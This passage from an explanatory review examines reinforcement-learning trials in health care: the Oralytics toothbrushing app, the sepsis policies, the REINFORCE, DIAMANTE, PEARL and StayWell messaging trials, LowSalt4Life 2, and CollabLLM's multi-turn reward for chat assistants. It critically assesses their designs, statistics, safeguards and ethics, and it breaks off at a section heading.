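Neither study was meant to measure survival. The XP2 entry presents that study as preparation for a future randomised trial at several hospitals, which would test whether the system improves patients' outcomes. OVISS was likewise a study of past records. So neither the AI Clinician nor the OVISS rule is supported by a trial that randomly assigned patients to a learned policy. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review, also describes most AI models for intensive care as still in development or validation.

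Even a good policy might change little if doctors use its advice badly. In *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 228 critical-care physicians made decisions about six written cases. The AI information moved their decisions towards its advice but did not significantly improve their quality. Doctors found it easier to correct poor advice when it came as a direct recommendation with fewer options. A trial of a sepsis policy would have to test the doctor and the software together, because the doses a patient receives depend on both.

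### Rules for software that changes after approval

Hospital practice changes over time, so a policy trained on old records may need retraining, and a retrained policy can recommend different doses from the one that regulators assessed. In the United States, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will test them and assess their risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, changes within it need no new application. Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system that continues to learn likewise needs no new assessment for changes that the provider defined in advance and the original assessment covered. *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* notes that the Act classes medical AI as high-risk and sets requirements for transparency,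 human oversight and monitoring after sale, though these duties do not yet apply. Both approaches suit occasional retraining better than a policy that changes continually while patients depend on it. Researchers have tried continual learning where mistakes do less harm, as with a toothbrushing app that learned during a clinical trial.

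## A toothbrushing app that learns during a clinical trial

The American Dental Association recommends brushing for two minutes twice a day, but many people don't manage it. Oralytics is a phone app that sends short prompts to adults at risk of dental disease around the times when they usually brush. A badly chosen prompt is at worst a nuisance, so the app's developers could let the policy change while people were using it, which would be unacceptable with sepsis patients. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the result in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*.

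The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), about five every two weeks. Each took part for 70 days and received an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing. The policy decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, for a total of 140 decisions per person. A separate program picked the message at random. It could be about a gift for the participant or for a favourite charity, a question, or a comment on earlier brushing. The software saved seven people's records incorrectly, so the team analysed the other 72.

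These participants did not brush on 48% of the occasions when the policy made a decision. When they did brush, they averaged 131 seconds, more than the recommended two minutes. Most of the room for improvement was therefore in the sessions they missed.

### Estimating how much a prompt helps

The policy relies on an outcome model, a regression that predicts the reward from the situation and the action. It describes the situation by four facts: whether it is morning or evening, how much the person brushed over the past week, how many prompts they received in that week, and whether they opened the app the day before. In simplified form, the model is

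expected reward = baseline(s) + (a − π) × benefit(s)

benefit(s) = β₀ + β₁ × evening + β₂ × recent brushing + β₃ × recent prompts + β₄ × app opened

Here a is 1 if the app sends a prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and π is the probability, set beforehand, of sending one. The baseline is another weighted sum of the same facts.

Subtracting π protects the estimate of the benefit from errors in the baseline. With π = 0.4, a prompt adds 0.6 times the benefit and no prompt subtracts 0.4 times the benefit, so the two differ by the full benefit. Because a − π averages zero over the random choice in any given situation, leaving something out of the baseline, such as people brushing less at weekends, makes the data noisier but does not bias the estimated benefit.

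The model is Bayesian, which means it starts with a range of plausible values for each β, called the prior, and narrows that range as data arrive. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* reports that the team could draw on an earlier study that tracked 32 people's brushing for 28 days. The team also ran a pilot with ten people in spring 2023.

To see how an update works, take a single situation in which the prior benefit is 0 seconds with a standard deviation of 17. Those are the trial's values for a morning after a day without opening the app, with the other two facts at the middle of their scales. The update weights the prior and the new data by their precision, which is one divided by the variance:

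new estimate = (prior mean / prior variance + observed difference / its variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / its variance)

In the model, a session's reward has a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, which is a variance of 3,878. After 100 mornings with a prompt and 100 without, the variance of the difference between their averages is 3,878 × (1/100 + 1/100), or about 78. If people brushed 10 seconds longer after prompts, the prior pulls the estimate a little towards zero, to 7.9 seconds, with a standard deviation of 7.8.

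### From an estimate to a decision

Thompson sampling draws one value at random from the plausible range for a prompt's benefit and sends the prompt if that value is positive, so the app explores in proportion to its uncertainty. If the app always took the action with the higher estimate, it could stop sending prompts after a few unlucky mornings and never collect the data showing that they work.

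Suppose the estimated benefit is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Under a normal distribution, 69% of the draws are above zero, so the app sends a prompt with probability 69%. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.25 and the estimate stays at 0.5, the probability rises to 98%.

Oralytics softens this rule. Plain Thompson sampling counts a draw as either positive or negative, however close to zero it is. Oralytics converts each possible benefit x into a sending probability along a smooth S-shaped curve and averages the result over the plausible range. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) give the curve in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*:

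ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / [1 + c × exp(−bx)]^k

L_min and L_max are the lowest and highest probabilities the app may use, b sets how steep the curve is, and c and k set its position and shape. *reBandit* (2024) describes a similar algorithm for MiWaves, an app for young adults who use cannabis, with limits of 0.2 and 0.8. With those limits and the other constants set to 1, the 69% in the example becomes 56%.

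The smooth curve makes the trial easier to replicate. Suppose prompts have no effect in some situation, and the standard deviation of the estimated effect has shrunk to 0.1. By chance, the estimate might be 0.1 in one run of the trial and −0.1 in another. Plain Thompson sampling would then send prompts 84% of the time in the first run and 16% in the second. More data would not reliably remove this difference, because the estimate can still fall on either side of zero as its range narrows. With the smooth curve, the rates would be about 51% and 49%.

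The limits help the analysis after the trial, because an app that almost always sends prompts leaves few occasions without one for comparison, as in the stretching example with 140 decisions. The drawback is that a person whom prompts don't help keeps getting some. With a floor of 0.2, that would be about 28 prompts in ten weeks.

### Charging for later annoyance

This learner is a contextual bandit, so it ignores the effect of today's prompt on next week. The team made up for that by changing the reward:

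reward = brushing score − cost of the prompt

The brushing score is in seconds. There is no penalty for not sending a prompt. A prompt incurs one penalty if the person has been brushing well and has had more than a set number of recent prompts. It incurs another if recent prompts exceed a second threshold, however well the person brushes. If the penalty were 15 seconds, for example, a prompt expected to add 10 seconds of brushing would have a net benefit of −5 seconds, and the app would tend not to send it.

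Estimating long-run effects directly would take far more data than 140 decisions per person provide. The charge is a substitute that needs less data, but the designers have to set its size and thresholds in advance. If they set the charge too low, the app will annoy people while its reward looks good.

### One policy for everyone

Every Sunday morning, the program updated the outcome model with all the data collected so far from all participants. This approach, called full pooling, gave two people in the same situation the same probability of a prompt, however each had responded to earlier prompts. The alternative was to learn a separate policy for each person from that person's data alone.

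Trella and colleagues ran simulations before the trial and chose full pooling. After the trial, they checked that choice by fitting a simulated participant to each of the 72 real participants' records and re-running the whole trial in simulation 500 times with each method.

| Brushing score in seconds (standard error) | One shared policy | One policy per person |
|---|---|---|
| Average over participants | 69.72 (0.047) | 69.38 (0.047) |
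| Participant a quarter of the way up from the bottom | 43.05 (0.091) | 43.02 (0.088) |

A shared policy gained an average of 0.35 seconds per session. The difference is about five times its standard error, so it is real within the simulation, but it is only 0.5%, or 49 seconds over ten weeks. There was no detectable difference for the people who brushed least. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but the results equally support the conclusion that whether to pool hardly mattered.

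The simulation may also favour pooling. Its designers ruled out the possibility that a prompt could make someone brush less at the next session, because they considered it nonsensical. If prompts do make some people brush less, a shared policy would keep sending prompts to those people, and this simulation could not show the harm.

HeartSteps, the app that suggests walks, has used partial pooling. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020) explain the method in *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data*. It splits each person's response into two parts:

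response of person i = average response + personal deviation of person i

The program estimates from everyone's data how widely the personal deviations vary. When people turn out to be alike, it relies mostly on the group, and when they differ, it gives more weight to each person's own record. If the group average is well known, the weight on a person's own data is

w = σ_u² / (σ_u² + s²)

where σ_u is the standard deviation of the personal deviations and s is the standard error of the person's own estimate. With the noise in the Oralytics model and 70 decisions of each kind, s is about 10.5 seconds. Suppose prompts add 4 seconds on average but seem to add 14 for one participant. If people differ by only 5 seconds, w is 0.18 and the estimate for this participant is 5.8 seconds. If they differ by 20, w is 0.78 and the estimate is 11.8. Full pooling corresponds to w = 0, and separate policies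 to w = 1.

In simulations built from an earlier activity trial, partial pooling had on average 26% lower regret than existing methods. MiWaves also used partial pooling. The Oralytics team's re-simulation compared only full pooling and no pooling, so it doesn't show whether partial pooling would have gained more than a third of a second.

### Had the algorithm learned anything?

During the trial, the estimated benefit of prompts rose steadily for mornings when the person had brushed poorly, had received prompts on 45% of recent occasions and had not opened the app the day before. The rise could mean that the algorithm had learned when prompts work, but estimates also drift by chance, and each Sunday's update changes which prompts are sent and therefore which data are collected next.

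Trella and colleagues therefore tested 16 situations, every combination of morning or evening, about 28 or 100 seconds of recent brushing, prompts on 20% or 45% of recent occasions, and app opened or not. For each one, they:

1. altered the simulated participants so that prompts had, on average, no effect in that situation, while leaving their effects elsewhere as close as possible to the originals;
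2. ran the learning algorithm through 500 simulated trials, with the real enrolment dates and Sunday updates;
3. compared the estimated benefit in the real trial, divided by its standard deviation, with the range that the simulated trials produced.

The team highlights three of the results:

| Situation | Real trial seemed to show | Simulated trials without an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, 28 seconds, prompts on 20% of occasions, app not opened | Prompts help | Different pattern, so probably real |
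| Morning, 100 seconds, prompts on 45% of occasions, app opened | Prompts don't help | Different pattern, so probably real |
| Morning, 28 seconds, prompts on 45% of occasions, app not opened | Prompts help | Very similar pattern, so probably chance |

The promising trend turned out to look like chance. The second finding is perhaps the most interesting, because the data contradicted the algorithm's prior. The prior was that a prompt adds 53 seconds on the day after someone opens the app, so the algorithm started with a probability of about 82% that a prompt would help then.

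This is a much better test than pointing to a rising curve, and it needs no extra participants. But the team judged the match from plotted curves, so the checks have no stated rate of false alarms. If each of the 16 checks had a 5% rate and they were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one false alarm. They are not independent, because all 16 estimates come from the same five βs, so it is hard to count how many separate discoveries there are. An algorithm can also correctly learn where prompts help even if the prompts add little to anyone's brushing.

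### Prompts that arrived after brushing

Participants gave their usual brushing times before they began, and the app used these to schedule its prompts for all 70 days. It could not check whether someone had brushed before sending a prompt, because the toothbrush data became available only once a night (Gazi, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025, *SigmaScheduling*).

In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) later compared these stated times with when participants actually brushed. They divided each day into a morning and an evening window. Participants both received a prompt and brushed in 1,808 windows, and in 47.6% of these they brushed before the prompt. Some participants kept close to their stated times, some drifted away from them, and others brushed hours earlier from the start. The published accounts differ on when prompts were due.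 Trella and colleagues say an hour before the stated time, while Gullapalli and colleagues say at the stated time.

The trial sent 3,319 prompts to the 69 people in this analysis, and about 26% came after the person had already brushed. These late prompts presumably did nothing for that session, yet the outcome model treated them like the others. If late prompts have no effect and the rest all work equally well, the measured benefit shrinks by 26%. By the formula for comparing two averages, the trial would then need 1.8 times as many decisions to detect the benefit as reliably. Better timing might have reduced the number of interactions needed more than any choice about pooling.

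### Rules for when the software fails

US trials funded by the National Institutes of Health must register their plans in advance, and for Oralytics the plan included the learning algorithm. If engineers had adjusted the algorithm whenever it misbehaved, nobody could have said afterwards which treatment the participants had received. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) add in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* that small changes can grow in such a system, because each decision influences the data behind later ones. The team therefore specified in advance how the software should handle failures:

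- If a phone could not get the latest schedule of prompts, it used the last one it had received.
- If the program could not build a schedule, it decided each prompt by a coin flip.
- If data were missing or malformed, the program stored the record but did not learn from it.

The first rule works because every morning the program computed a schedule for all of a participant's remaining days. It used current information for the first day, a best guess for the next two weeks, and coin flips after that. Phones fetched new schedules only when their owners opened the app. Someone who stopped opening it would have received random prompts from the third week on, so the people who had lost interest benefited least from what the algorithm learned.

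All three rules came into use:

| Date | Fault | Participants affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Could not read the database | 1 | Coin flips |
| 16–17 November 2023 | Learning service down | 23 | Last schedule on the phone |
| 17 November 2023 | Could not read the database | 1 | Coin flips |
| 25–30 November 2023 | No data on app use | 1 | Record not used for learning |
| 15–16 December 2023 | No data on app use | 1 | Record not used for learning |
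| 24–25 January 2024 | Learning service down | 24 | Last schedule on the phone |
| 21 February 2024 | Could not read the database | 5 | Coin flips |

Some of the November and December dates in the published table must be misprints, because they are given as 2024, after the trial had ended. Five people joined every two weeks and stayed for ten weeks, so about 25 were in the trial at any time. The two large outages probably affected nearly all of them, but they affected fewer than 2% of the trial's decisions.

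Staff and software also monitored the trial for problems that no rule covered. The team sorted possible faults by severity. Red faults, such as sending far too many prompts, could harm participants or ruin the data. Yellow faults stopped the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green faults only needed documenting for the later analysis. Automatic emails reported faults to the engineers, and staff checked each participant's prompt count on a dashboard every day.

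Early in the Oralytics trial, staff doing the daily check noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The learning algorithm was working, but another program had not waited long enough for its output and had sent some phones blank schedules. A check on the learning algorithm alone would not have caught this. Engineers fixed the problem the next business day. In MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants on the first day, but the algorithm's list still included them. As a result, the algorithm applied the wrong rule, and one person received the decision meant for another. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report both cases in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*.

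The ban on improvised changes also has a drawback. The app used the brushing times recorded at enrolment until the trial ended, even though nightly data from the toothbrushes showed that some of those times were wrong. A plan registered in advance could have included a rule for updating them.

### What the participants are owed

UCLA's ethics board approved the study and its consent procedure, and participants had to agree to ten weeks of automatic data collection at home. Besides privacy, informed consent for a trial like this should explain that chance partly decides what people receive, that the system uses their responses to choose other people's prompts, and that it will sometimes send a prompt it predicts will be useless because researchers need the comparison. Sending such prompts is defensible when the only harm is an unwanted notification, but it would not be defensible to give patients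 a doubtful dose of vasopressors with at least a 20% probability for the same reason.

Later participants also benefit more from the learning. The first people to enrol, in September, got prompts based mostly on the team's prior guesses, while those who joined in spring got prompts based on months of other people's data. Pooling data across participants makes this inequality unavoidable, but it is easier to justify if the early policy is already reasonable and participants can leave at any time.

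Researchers also owe participants working software. Gullapalli and colleagues left ten people out of their analysis because synchronisation faults had caused messages to reach them outside the intended 70 days. The list of outages doesn't include these faults. An extra message about brushing is a small matter, but the study hadn't planned for it. Another seven people gave ten weeks of data, but a fault in saving it made it useless to the main analysis.

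The participants should also get an answer to the question they helped to study, which is whether sending a prompt improves the next brushing session compared with sending none. Trella and colleagues left this registered primary analysis to a later publication, which does not seem to have appeared yet. So there is evidence that the algorithm learned something about a few situations, but no published estimate of how much the prompts improved brushing.

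### A second trial with less to learn

The team had expected to start a follow-up trial in spring 2025. Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, lists a start date of 1 January 2026 and an expected completion date of September 2027. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy, which has the same title, the trial will randomly assign 230 adults to two equal groups for 19 weeks. Both groups will get the electric toothbrush and ordinary instruction, and one will also get the app's coaching. The main outcome is the change in how well people keep to the recommended frequency and duration of brushing. This design can show whether people brush better with the app than without it. The first trial could compare occasions with and without a prompt, but it could not show this because everyone had the app.

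The registry entry describes reinforcement learning that adjusts the timing, frequency and content of prompts. Gullapalli and colleagues describe something simpler. The app decides whether to send a prompt by a coin flip, with no Thompson sampling, and learns only when to send it. A regression for each participant predicts the next brushing time and how uncertain that prediction is, and the app sets

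prompt time = predicted brushing time − α × uncertainty

so people with irregular habits get their prompts earlier. With α = 1, someone whom the model expects to brush at 8:00, give or take half an hour, would get a prompt at 7:30, and someone with an uncertainty of two hours would get it at 6:00.

Twenty people had finished by 20 April 2026, which suggests that some started before the registered date or stayed for less than the full period. In 58.8% of the sessions in which they brushed, the adaptive time fell within the three hours before brushing, compared with 48.8% for the times they had stated themselves. With a two-hour limit, the improvement was not statistically significant. These figures measure timing, and the trial's effect on brushing is still unknown.

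Deciding by coin flip whether to send each prompt gives cleaner data on whether prompts work than using a policy that has begun to favour one option. But if the coached group brushes better, the cause could be the messages, the gifts, the feedback or the timing. To test whether learning helps, researchers would have to compare the adaptive app with the same app running on a fixed rule.

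## Three randomized trials of learned health messages

Three randomised trials have tested whether learned messages change people's behaviour, each with different comparison groups. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the REINFORCE trial, which compared learned text messages about diabetes tablets with no messages. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) describes DIAMANTE, which encouraged walking and also had a group that received random messages. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of PEARL, an exercise trial by Google in its Fitbit app. PEARL compared learned messages with random ones, with messages chosen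 by a fixed rule, and with none.

### What each comparison measures

The difference between learned messages and no messages has two parts:

learned − none = (random − none) + (learned − random)

In PEARL's second month, people who received learned messages had gained 210 more steps a day than people who received none. Being messaged at all accounted for 63 of those steps, as measured in the group that received random messages, and the algorithm's choices accounted for the other 147. Without the random group, all 210 steps would have been attributed to learning.

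In the second month, the group without messages walked 289 more steps a day than before the trial, perhaps because spring had arrived or because its members had joined after an unusually inactive month. The group that received learned messages gained 490, so a before-and-after study of that group alone would have made the benefit look more than twice as large.

When learned messages outperform random ones, the comparison doesn't show whether the algorithm matched messages to people or found a message that works better for nearly everyone. To tell which, a trial would need another group that gets each type of message as often as the learned group does, but in random order, and none of the three trials had one.

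| | REINFORCE | DIAMANTE | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 60 adults with type 2 diabetes and high blood sugar | 168 adults with diabetes and symptoms of depression | 7,711 Fitbit users who averaged under 8,000 steps a day |
| Length | 6 months | 24 weeks | 60 days |
| Groups | Learned; none | Learned; random; app with a weekly question about mood | Learned; random; fixed rule; none |
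| Algorithm | Contextual bandit (Microsoft Personalizer) | Contextual bandit with Thompson sampling | Contextual bandit that mixes predicted best and random choices |
| Information it used | Patient characteristics, time since each type of message, whether the patient had already taken that day's tablets | Earlier steps and messages, age, gender, depression score | Age, weight, survey answers, step history, message ratings, day of the week |
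| Reward | Share of the day's doses taken | Steps over the coming day | Change in steps over 24 hours from the person's usual level |
| Main outcome | Average share of doses taken | Trend in daily steps | Change in daily steps from the month before to month 2 |
| Learned against none, or against the mood question (95% interval) | +13.6 percentage points (1.7 to 27.1) | Daily steps rose faster by 2.80 per day (1.13 to 4.47) | +210 steps (46 to 374) |
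| Learned against random | Not tested | Faster by 3.26 per day (1.60 to 4.92) | +147 steps (−15 to 309) |
| Learned against fixed rule | Not tested | Not tested | +135 steps (−25 to 295) |
| Losses | 4 of 60 did not finish, but the analysis included them | 27 of 195 left out | 5,752 of 13,463 left out, including 1,522 who withdrew |

The PEARL intervals follow from its published standard errors.

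### REINFORCE: learned messages against none

Both groups in REINFORCE received electronic pill bottles that recorded when patients took their tablets. Each day the algorithm chose which of five features the next text would have, such as positive or negative wording, a mention of loved ones, or the number of days in the past week the patient had taken the tablets. A program then picked a text with those features from a set of 128.

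Patients who got texts took 74.3% of their doses and the others took 67.7%, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. The published standard deviations imply an interval from about −9 to 22 points for that gap. It grew to 13.6 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as education and the number of medicines. Adjusting for imbalances is normal, but in a trial of 60 people this result depends heavily on it. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 12.5 points, but the actual one was about 30. With that much variation, the usual formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 22 points.

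Lauffenburger and colleagues also report signs that the algorithm learned. It moved from negative towards positive wording, and by the end the features of the texts explained over 40% of the variation in daily adherence. The texts may not have caused that variation. Patients took 91% of their doses on days when the text reported their recent record, compared with 76% for most other features, but the algorithm may have sent those texts to people who were already taking their tablets. The trial had no group that received generic texts, so the researchers acknowledge that it can't show what personalisation added.

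### DIAMANTE: learned messages against random ones

DIAMANTE recruited patients from public clinics in San Francisco and through web advertisements. The learned and random groups could get two messages a day, one about their step count and one to motivate them. The algorithm chose the type of each message and the time of day, and could leave either message out.

In the learned group, the average step count rose by 3.61 steps each day, or 606 steps (19%) over 24 weeks. It rose by 59 steps in the random group and 136 in the group that got only the mood question. Taken at face value, this is the strongest evidence in the three trials that an algorithm's choices changed behaviour.

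The interval is probably too narrow, though. The analysis allowed each person a different average level but assumed that everyone in a group shared the same trend. If people's changes over 24 weeks varied with a standard deviation of 1,500 steps, the 548-step advantage over the random group would have a margin of error of about 560 steps either way, so it could be chance. The learned group also started low, with 2,277 steps on the first day against 3,471 in the random group, and people who start unusually low tend to rise anyway.

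The algorithm also sent more messages, about 1.85 a day compared with 1.56 in the random group. It left out the comment on steps 6% of the time, compared with 19.5% in the random group, and the motivational message 9.3% of the time, compared with 24.3%. The algorithm chose how often to send messages, so the comparison is still a fair test of the whole system, but it can't show that better-chosen content made the difference. Phones counted the steps, so more frequent comments on steps may also have led people to carry their phones more.

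### PEARL: a larger test with equal numbers of messages

PEARL avoided the difference in the number of messages by sending one a day in every group that got messages. The algorithm chose each message's theme from a set of six, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and whether to send it in the morning or afternoon. It pooled everyone's data and updated its model weekly. The fixed rule sent each person more messages about the barriers they had reported in an entry survey.

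In the first month, people with learned messages gained 218 more steps a day than people with random ones (64 to 372) and 238 more than people under the fixed rule (86 to 391). The team's four main comparisons were all in the second month, and none was statistically significant. The 210-step advantage over no messages was significant, but that comparison was not one of the four. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the results, gives a P value of 0.076 for learned against random messages, or 0.195 after correction for multiple comparisons. The fixed rule did no better than random choice, with a difference of 12 steps (−148 to 172).

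The trial may have measured the effect more precisely than these results suggest. The published standard errors almost exactly match those calculated by treating each group's averages before and during the trial as coming from different people. Active people tend to stay active, so comparing each person with themselves would normally give a narrower interval. If a person's two monthly averages had a correlation of 0.6, for example, the interval for learned against random messages would run from about 41 to 253 steps. But Lee and colleagues warn that pooled learning can make the intervals from a standard analysis too narrow.

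The published account is also unclear about how often the app followed its own predictions. It defines ε as the probability of choosing a message at random and sets it to 0.7 or 0.8, but it also describes a lower ε as more exploratory, which fits the opposite definition. The app may have used its best prediction for most messages or for only 20 to 30% of them. If only a quarter of the messages were learned choices, an average gain of 147 steps would mean that each of those added nearly 600 steps on average, assuming the effects don't carry over between days.

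### Why the effects are small or fade

Each PEARL participant got 60 messages spread over 12 combinations of theme and time, an average of five per combination. Step counts also vary a lot from day to day. If a person's daily count has a standard deviation of 3,000 steps, detecting a 200-step difference between two messages would take about 3,500 days with each. No trial can collect that much data from one person, so an algorithm has to rely on what worked for others.

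StayWell, a trial of mental health messages by some of the DIAMANTE researchers, used an algorithm that learned from each person separately. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,121 adults over 60 days. The algorithm chose among 21 combinations of message type and time, so it could try each one fewer than three times on average. People in the learned group got about eight messages of each type on average, as they would have by chance. Their depression scores fell by 3.1 points, compared with 2.5 with random messages and 2.7 with only a daily question about mood, but the differences were not significant. The researchers suspect that the algorithm had too little data per person, but they also suggest that answering the mood question helps by itself. They did not test an algorithm that pooled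 data across people, so the trial can't confirm the first explanation.

Weak message content is another possible explanation. PEARL can partly distinguish this from poor selection because one group received random messages and another received none. Random messages added only 63 steps in the second month, with an interval from −102 to 228. Messages that the algorithm chose from the same library did better in the first month, which suggests that at least some messages worked. Users gave the lowest ratings to messages about physical opportunities, which often assumed there were pavements or stairs nearby. The fixed rule sent more of these than the other methods.

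People may also stop noticing messages, which researchers call habituation. A shrinking gap between the groups with and without messages would be a better sign of this than a falling step count. A falling count can't establish habituation, because PEARL participants without messages also walked about 4.5 fewer steps with each day of the trial. The learned group's lead over the group without messages dropped from 296 steps in the first month to 210 in the second. But a day-by-day model estimated that the gap shrank by only 0.6 steps a day, with an interval from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 2.2, so the fading may be chance. DIAMANTE's analysis fitted a straight line to each group, so it could not have revealed a benefit that grew and then faded.

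Lee and colleagues attribute the smaller second-month effect to the reward, which covered only the next 24 hours and ignored later annoyance. Habituation, in which people respond less to messages as they get used to them, would produce much the same pattern. A trial would need two learning groups with the same messages to separate these explanations, with one group's algorithm rewarded for the next day's activity and the other's for activity over several weeks. None of these trials had that design, and none lasted long enough to show whether people's health improved.

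### Burden, harm and who benefited

The main reports of the three trials do not give counts of injuries or other medical harms. People who walk more can fall, and people who take more diabetes medicine can develop low blood sugar, so the missing counts are not evidence of safety. In *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention*, Leng, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2025) looked for a different possible harm in DIAMANTE by checking whether patients' ratings of communication with their doctors changed. On a scale from 25 to 100, the change in the learned group was 6.3 points worse than in the control group, but the interval ran from 13.8 points worse to 1.3 points better.

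StayWell automatically checked for words that might signal danger. The check raised 20 alerts, and 19 were false alarms, including one set off by the word "skills". The other came from a participant who had written about wanting to die. The lead researcher confirmed that the person was safe and sent details of crisis lines. A learning algorithm whose only input is mood ratings from 1 to 9 would not have detected that emergency.

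The daily tips in StayWell may also have tired people, since participants who got only the mood question answered it 81% of the time, compared with 74% in the learned group. In PEARL, withdrawals were highest in the group without messages, at 13.5%, probably because people realised they weren't getting any. Satisfaction surveys are unreliable here. In PEARL, 37% of respondents in the learned group rated the messages' customisation and relevance favourably, compared with 27% in the random group. But 11% of respondents in the group without messages did too, and 49% of that group would have recommended messages they had never received.

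The benefits seemed to differ between groups. In REINFORCE, the texts raised adherence by 33.6 points among patients with moderately high blood sugar, according to the main text (the abstract gives 36.6), and had no clear effect on those with the highest levels. Lauffenburger and colleagues suggest that the second group may have needed stronger treatment as well as reminders. In DIAMANTE, the learned group's daily steps rose by 31% among clinic patients and 12% among people recruited online, but the group clearly outperformed the others only in the clinic sample, which had 63 people across three groups. In StayWell, learned messages beat random ones for people with milder depression, but the researchers looked for this only after the main result had disappointed them. These differences are worth testing again, but they are too uncertain to use in deciding who should get such an app. PEARL's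 participants were 86% women, and all of them already owned a fitness tracker.

### Optimising app opening to reduce salt

LowSalt4Life 2 has a comparison group well suited to isolating the effect of learning. The trial tests an app that helps people with high blood pressure choose food with less salt. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, explain that half the participants get the app alone, while the rest also get notifications on 80% of their arrivals at a grocery store or restaurant. After two months, the trial randomly divides the group that gets notifications. Some stay on the 80% rule, while a learning algorithm starts to decide when to notify the others. Comparing these two subgroups will show what learning added, since both have the same app and the same notifications.

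The trial's goal is lower salt intake, but the phone can't detect what someone buys or eats, so the algorithm's reward is whether the person opens the app within 30 minutes of arriving. That is a reasonable substitute early on, when people need to look up low-salt options. Later, someone who has learned which soup to buy may stop opening the app. The algorithm then counts the notifications as failures and sends fewer, even if a reminder would still help. The team accepted this because people would probably be tired of notifications by then. The reward can also overstate a notification's effect, since someone may open the app without changing what they buy.

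The team expected each person to make only two to four of these arrivals a week, or roughly 17 to 35 in two months. It therefore updates each person's policy only twice, after two months and after four. Computing time was another reason to limit updates. In simulations, a model with every interaction between circumstances took more than 14 days per run. A simple model did best when notifications worked equally well in every situation, but fell far behind when their effect varied. The team chose a model that adds interactions only when there are enough data to estimate them.

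The algorithm may face situations for which it has no data, such as the first cold weather after recruitment starts in summer. The team's rule is then to use the probability from the closest known category, such as "cool", or to average over the known categories. When a phone can't report the weather, the program records it as "unknown" and treats that as a separate category.

The researchers also download the algorithm's output and compare it with their own runs of the same model. These checks exposed a data collection fault caused by software updates, which the team fixed within days. In StayWell, a coding error kept 97 people in the learned group from getting the messages the algorithm was supposed to choose. Its researchers removed them from the analysis, which made that group's results harder to compare with those of the originally randomized groups.

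## Chat assistants trained on user reactions

The health apps could count steps or record when someone opened a pill bottle. A chat assistant rarely has such a measure of whether it helped. Its users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button but don't have to, and someone who asks how to settle a quarrel with a sister may not know for weeks whether the advice was good.

Having many users does not solve this problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. But as with the stretching app's reminders, each conversation shows only how a user reacted to the reply they got, not how they would have reacted to another. Developers therefore train assistants with simulated users or rely on quick signs of approval from real ones.

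### Rewarding a reply for what follows

A chat assistant runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often finish training the model with a reward model that scores each reply on its own. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes assistants passive, because a full answer to a vague request scores better than a clarifying question, even if the answer rests on a wrong guess that the user then has to correct.

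Their method scores a reply by the whole conversation it leads to:

reward of a reply = average of R over possible continuations

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

The task score measures how well the final result meets the user's goal, for example whether code passes its tests. The middle term is a penalty for how much the user has to read and write. The judge is another language model, which rates how engaging and interactive the conversation was from 0 to 1.

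To estimate the average, the system simulates three continuations of up to two turns each, with the language model GPT-4o-mini as the user. Only the simulated user knows the goal, such as the finished article. It is instructed to start with a vague request, make occasional mistakes and mention personal preferences.

Suppose a user asks for a short program but leaves out an important detail. If the assistant guesses the detail, one of three continuations might end with working code, with 1,600 tokens used and a judge's score of 0.3. At the team's setting for code, a penalty of λ = 0.0005 per token, the reward is 0.33 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.17. If the assistant asks about the detail, two of three continuations might end with working code, with 1,200 tokens used and a judge's score of 0.7. The reward is then 0.67 − 0.6 + 0.7 = 0.77, so training favours asking.

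Wu and colleagues report a case in which a simulated user wanted code to split a text file into words. The untrained assistant assumed that the user also wanted common words removed, and its code was wrong. The trained assistant asked about such choices first. A judge that rated only the immediate reply's helpfulness scored the guess higher, but the reward that accounted for the next two or three turns was clearly higher for the question.

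Collecting these continuations from people would have been impractical. The training data for document writing alone covered 2,303 turns, and comparing just two replies at each turn takes about 27,600 simulated turns. In the team's later study with people, a conversation of at least eight turns took 28.4 minutes on average and cost $10. At that rate, 27,600 turns would take roughly 1,600 hours and cost about $35,000.

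### CollabLLM's results

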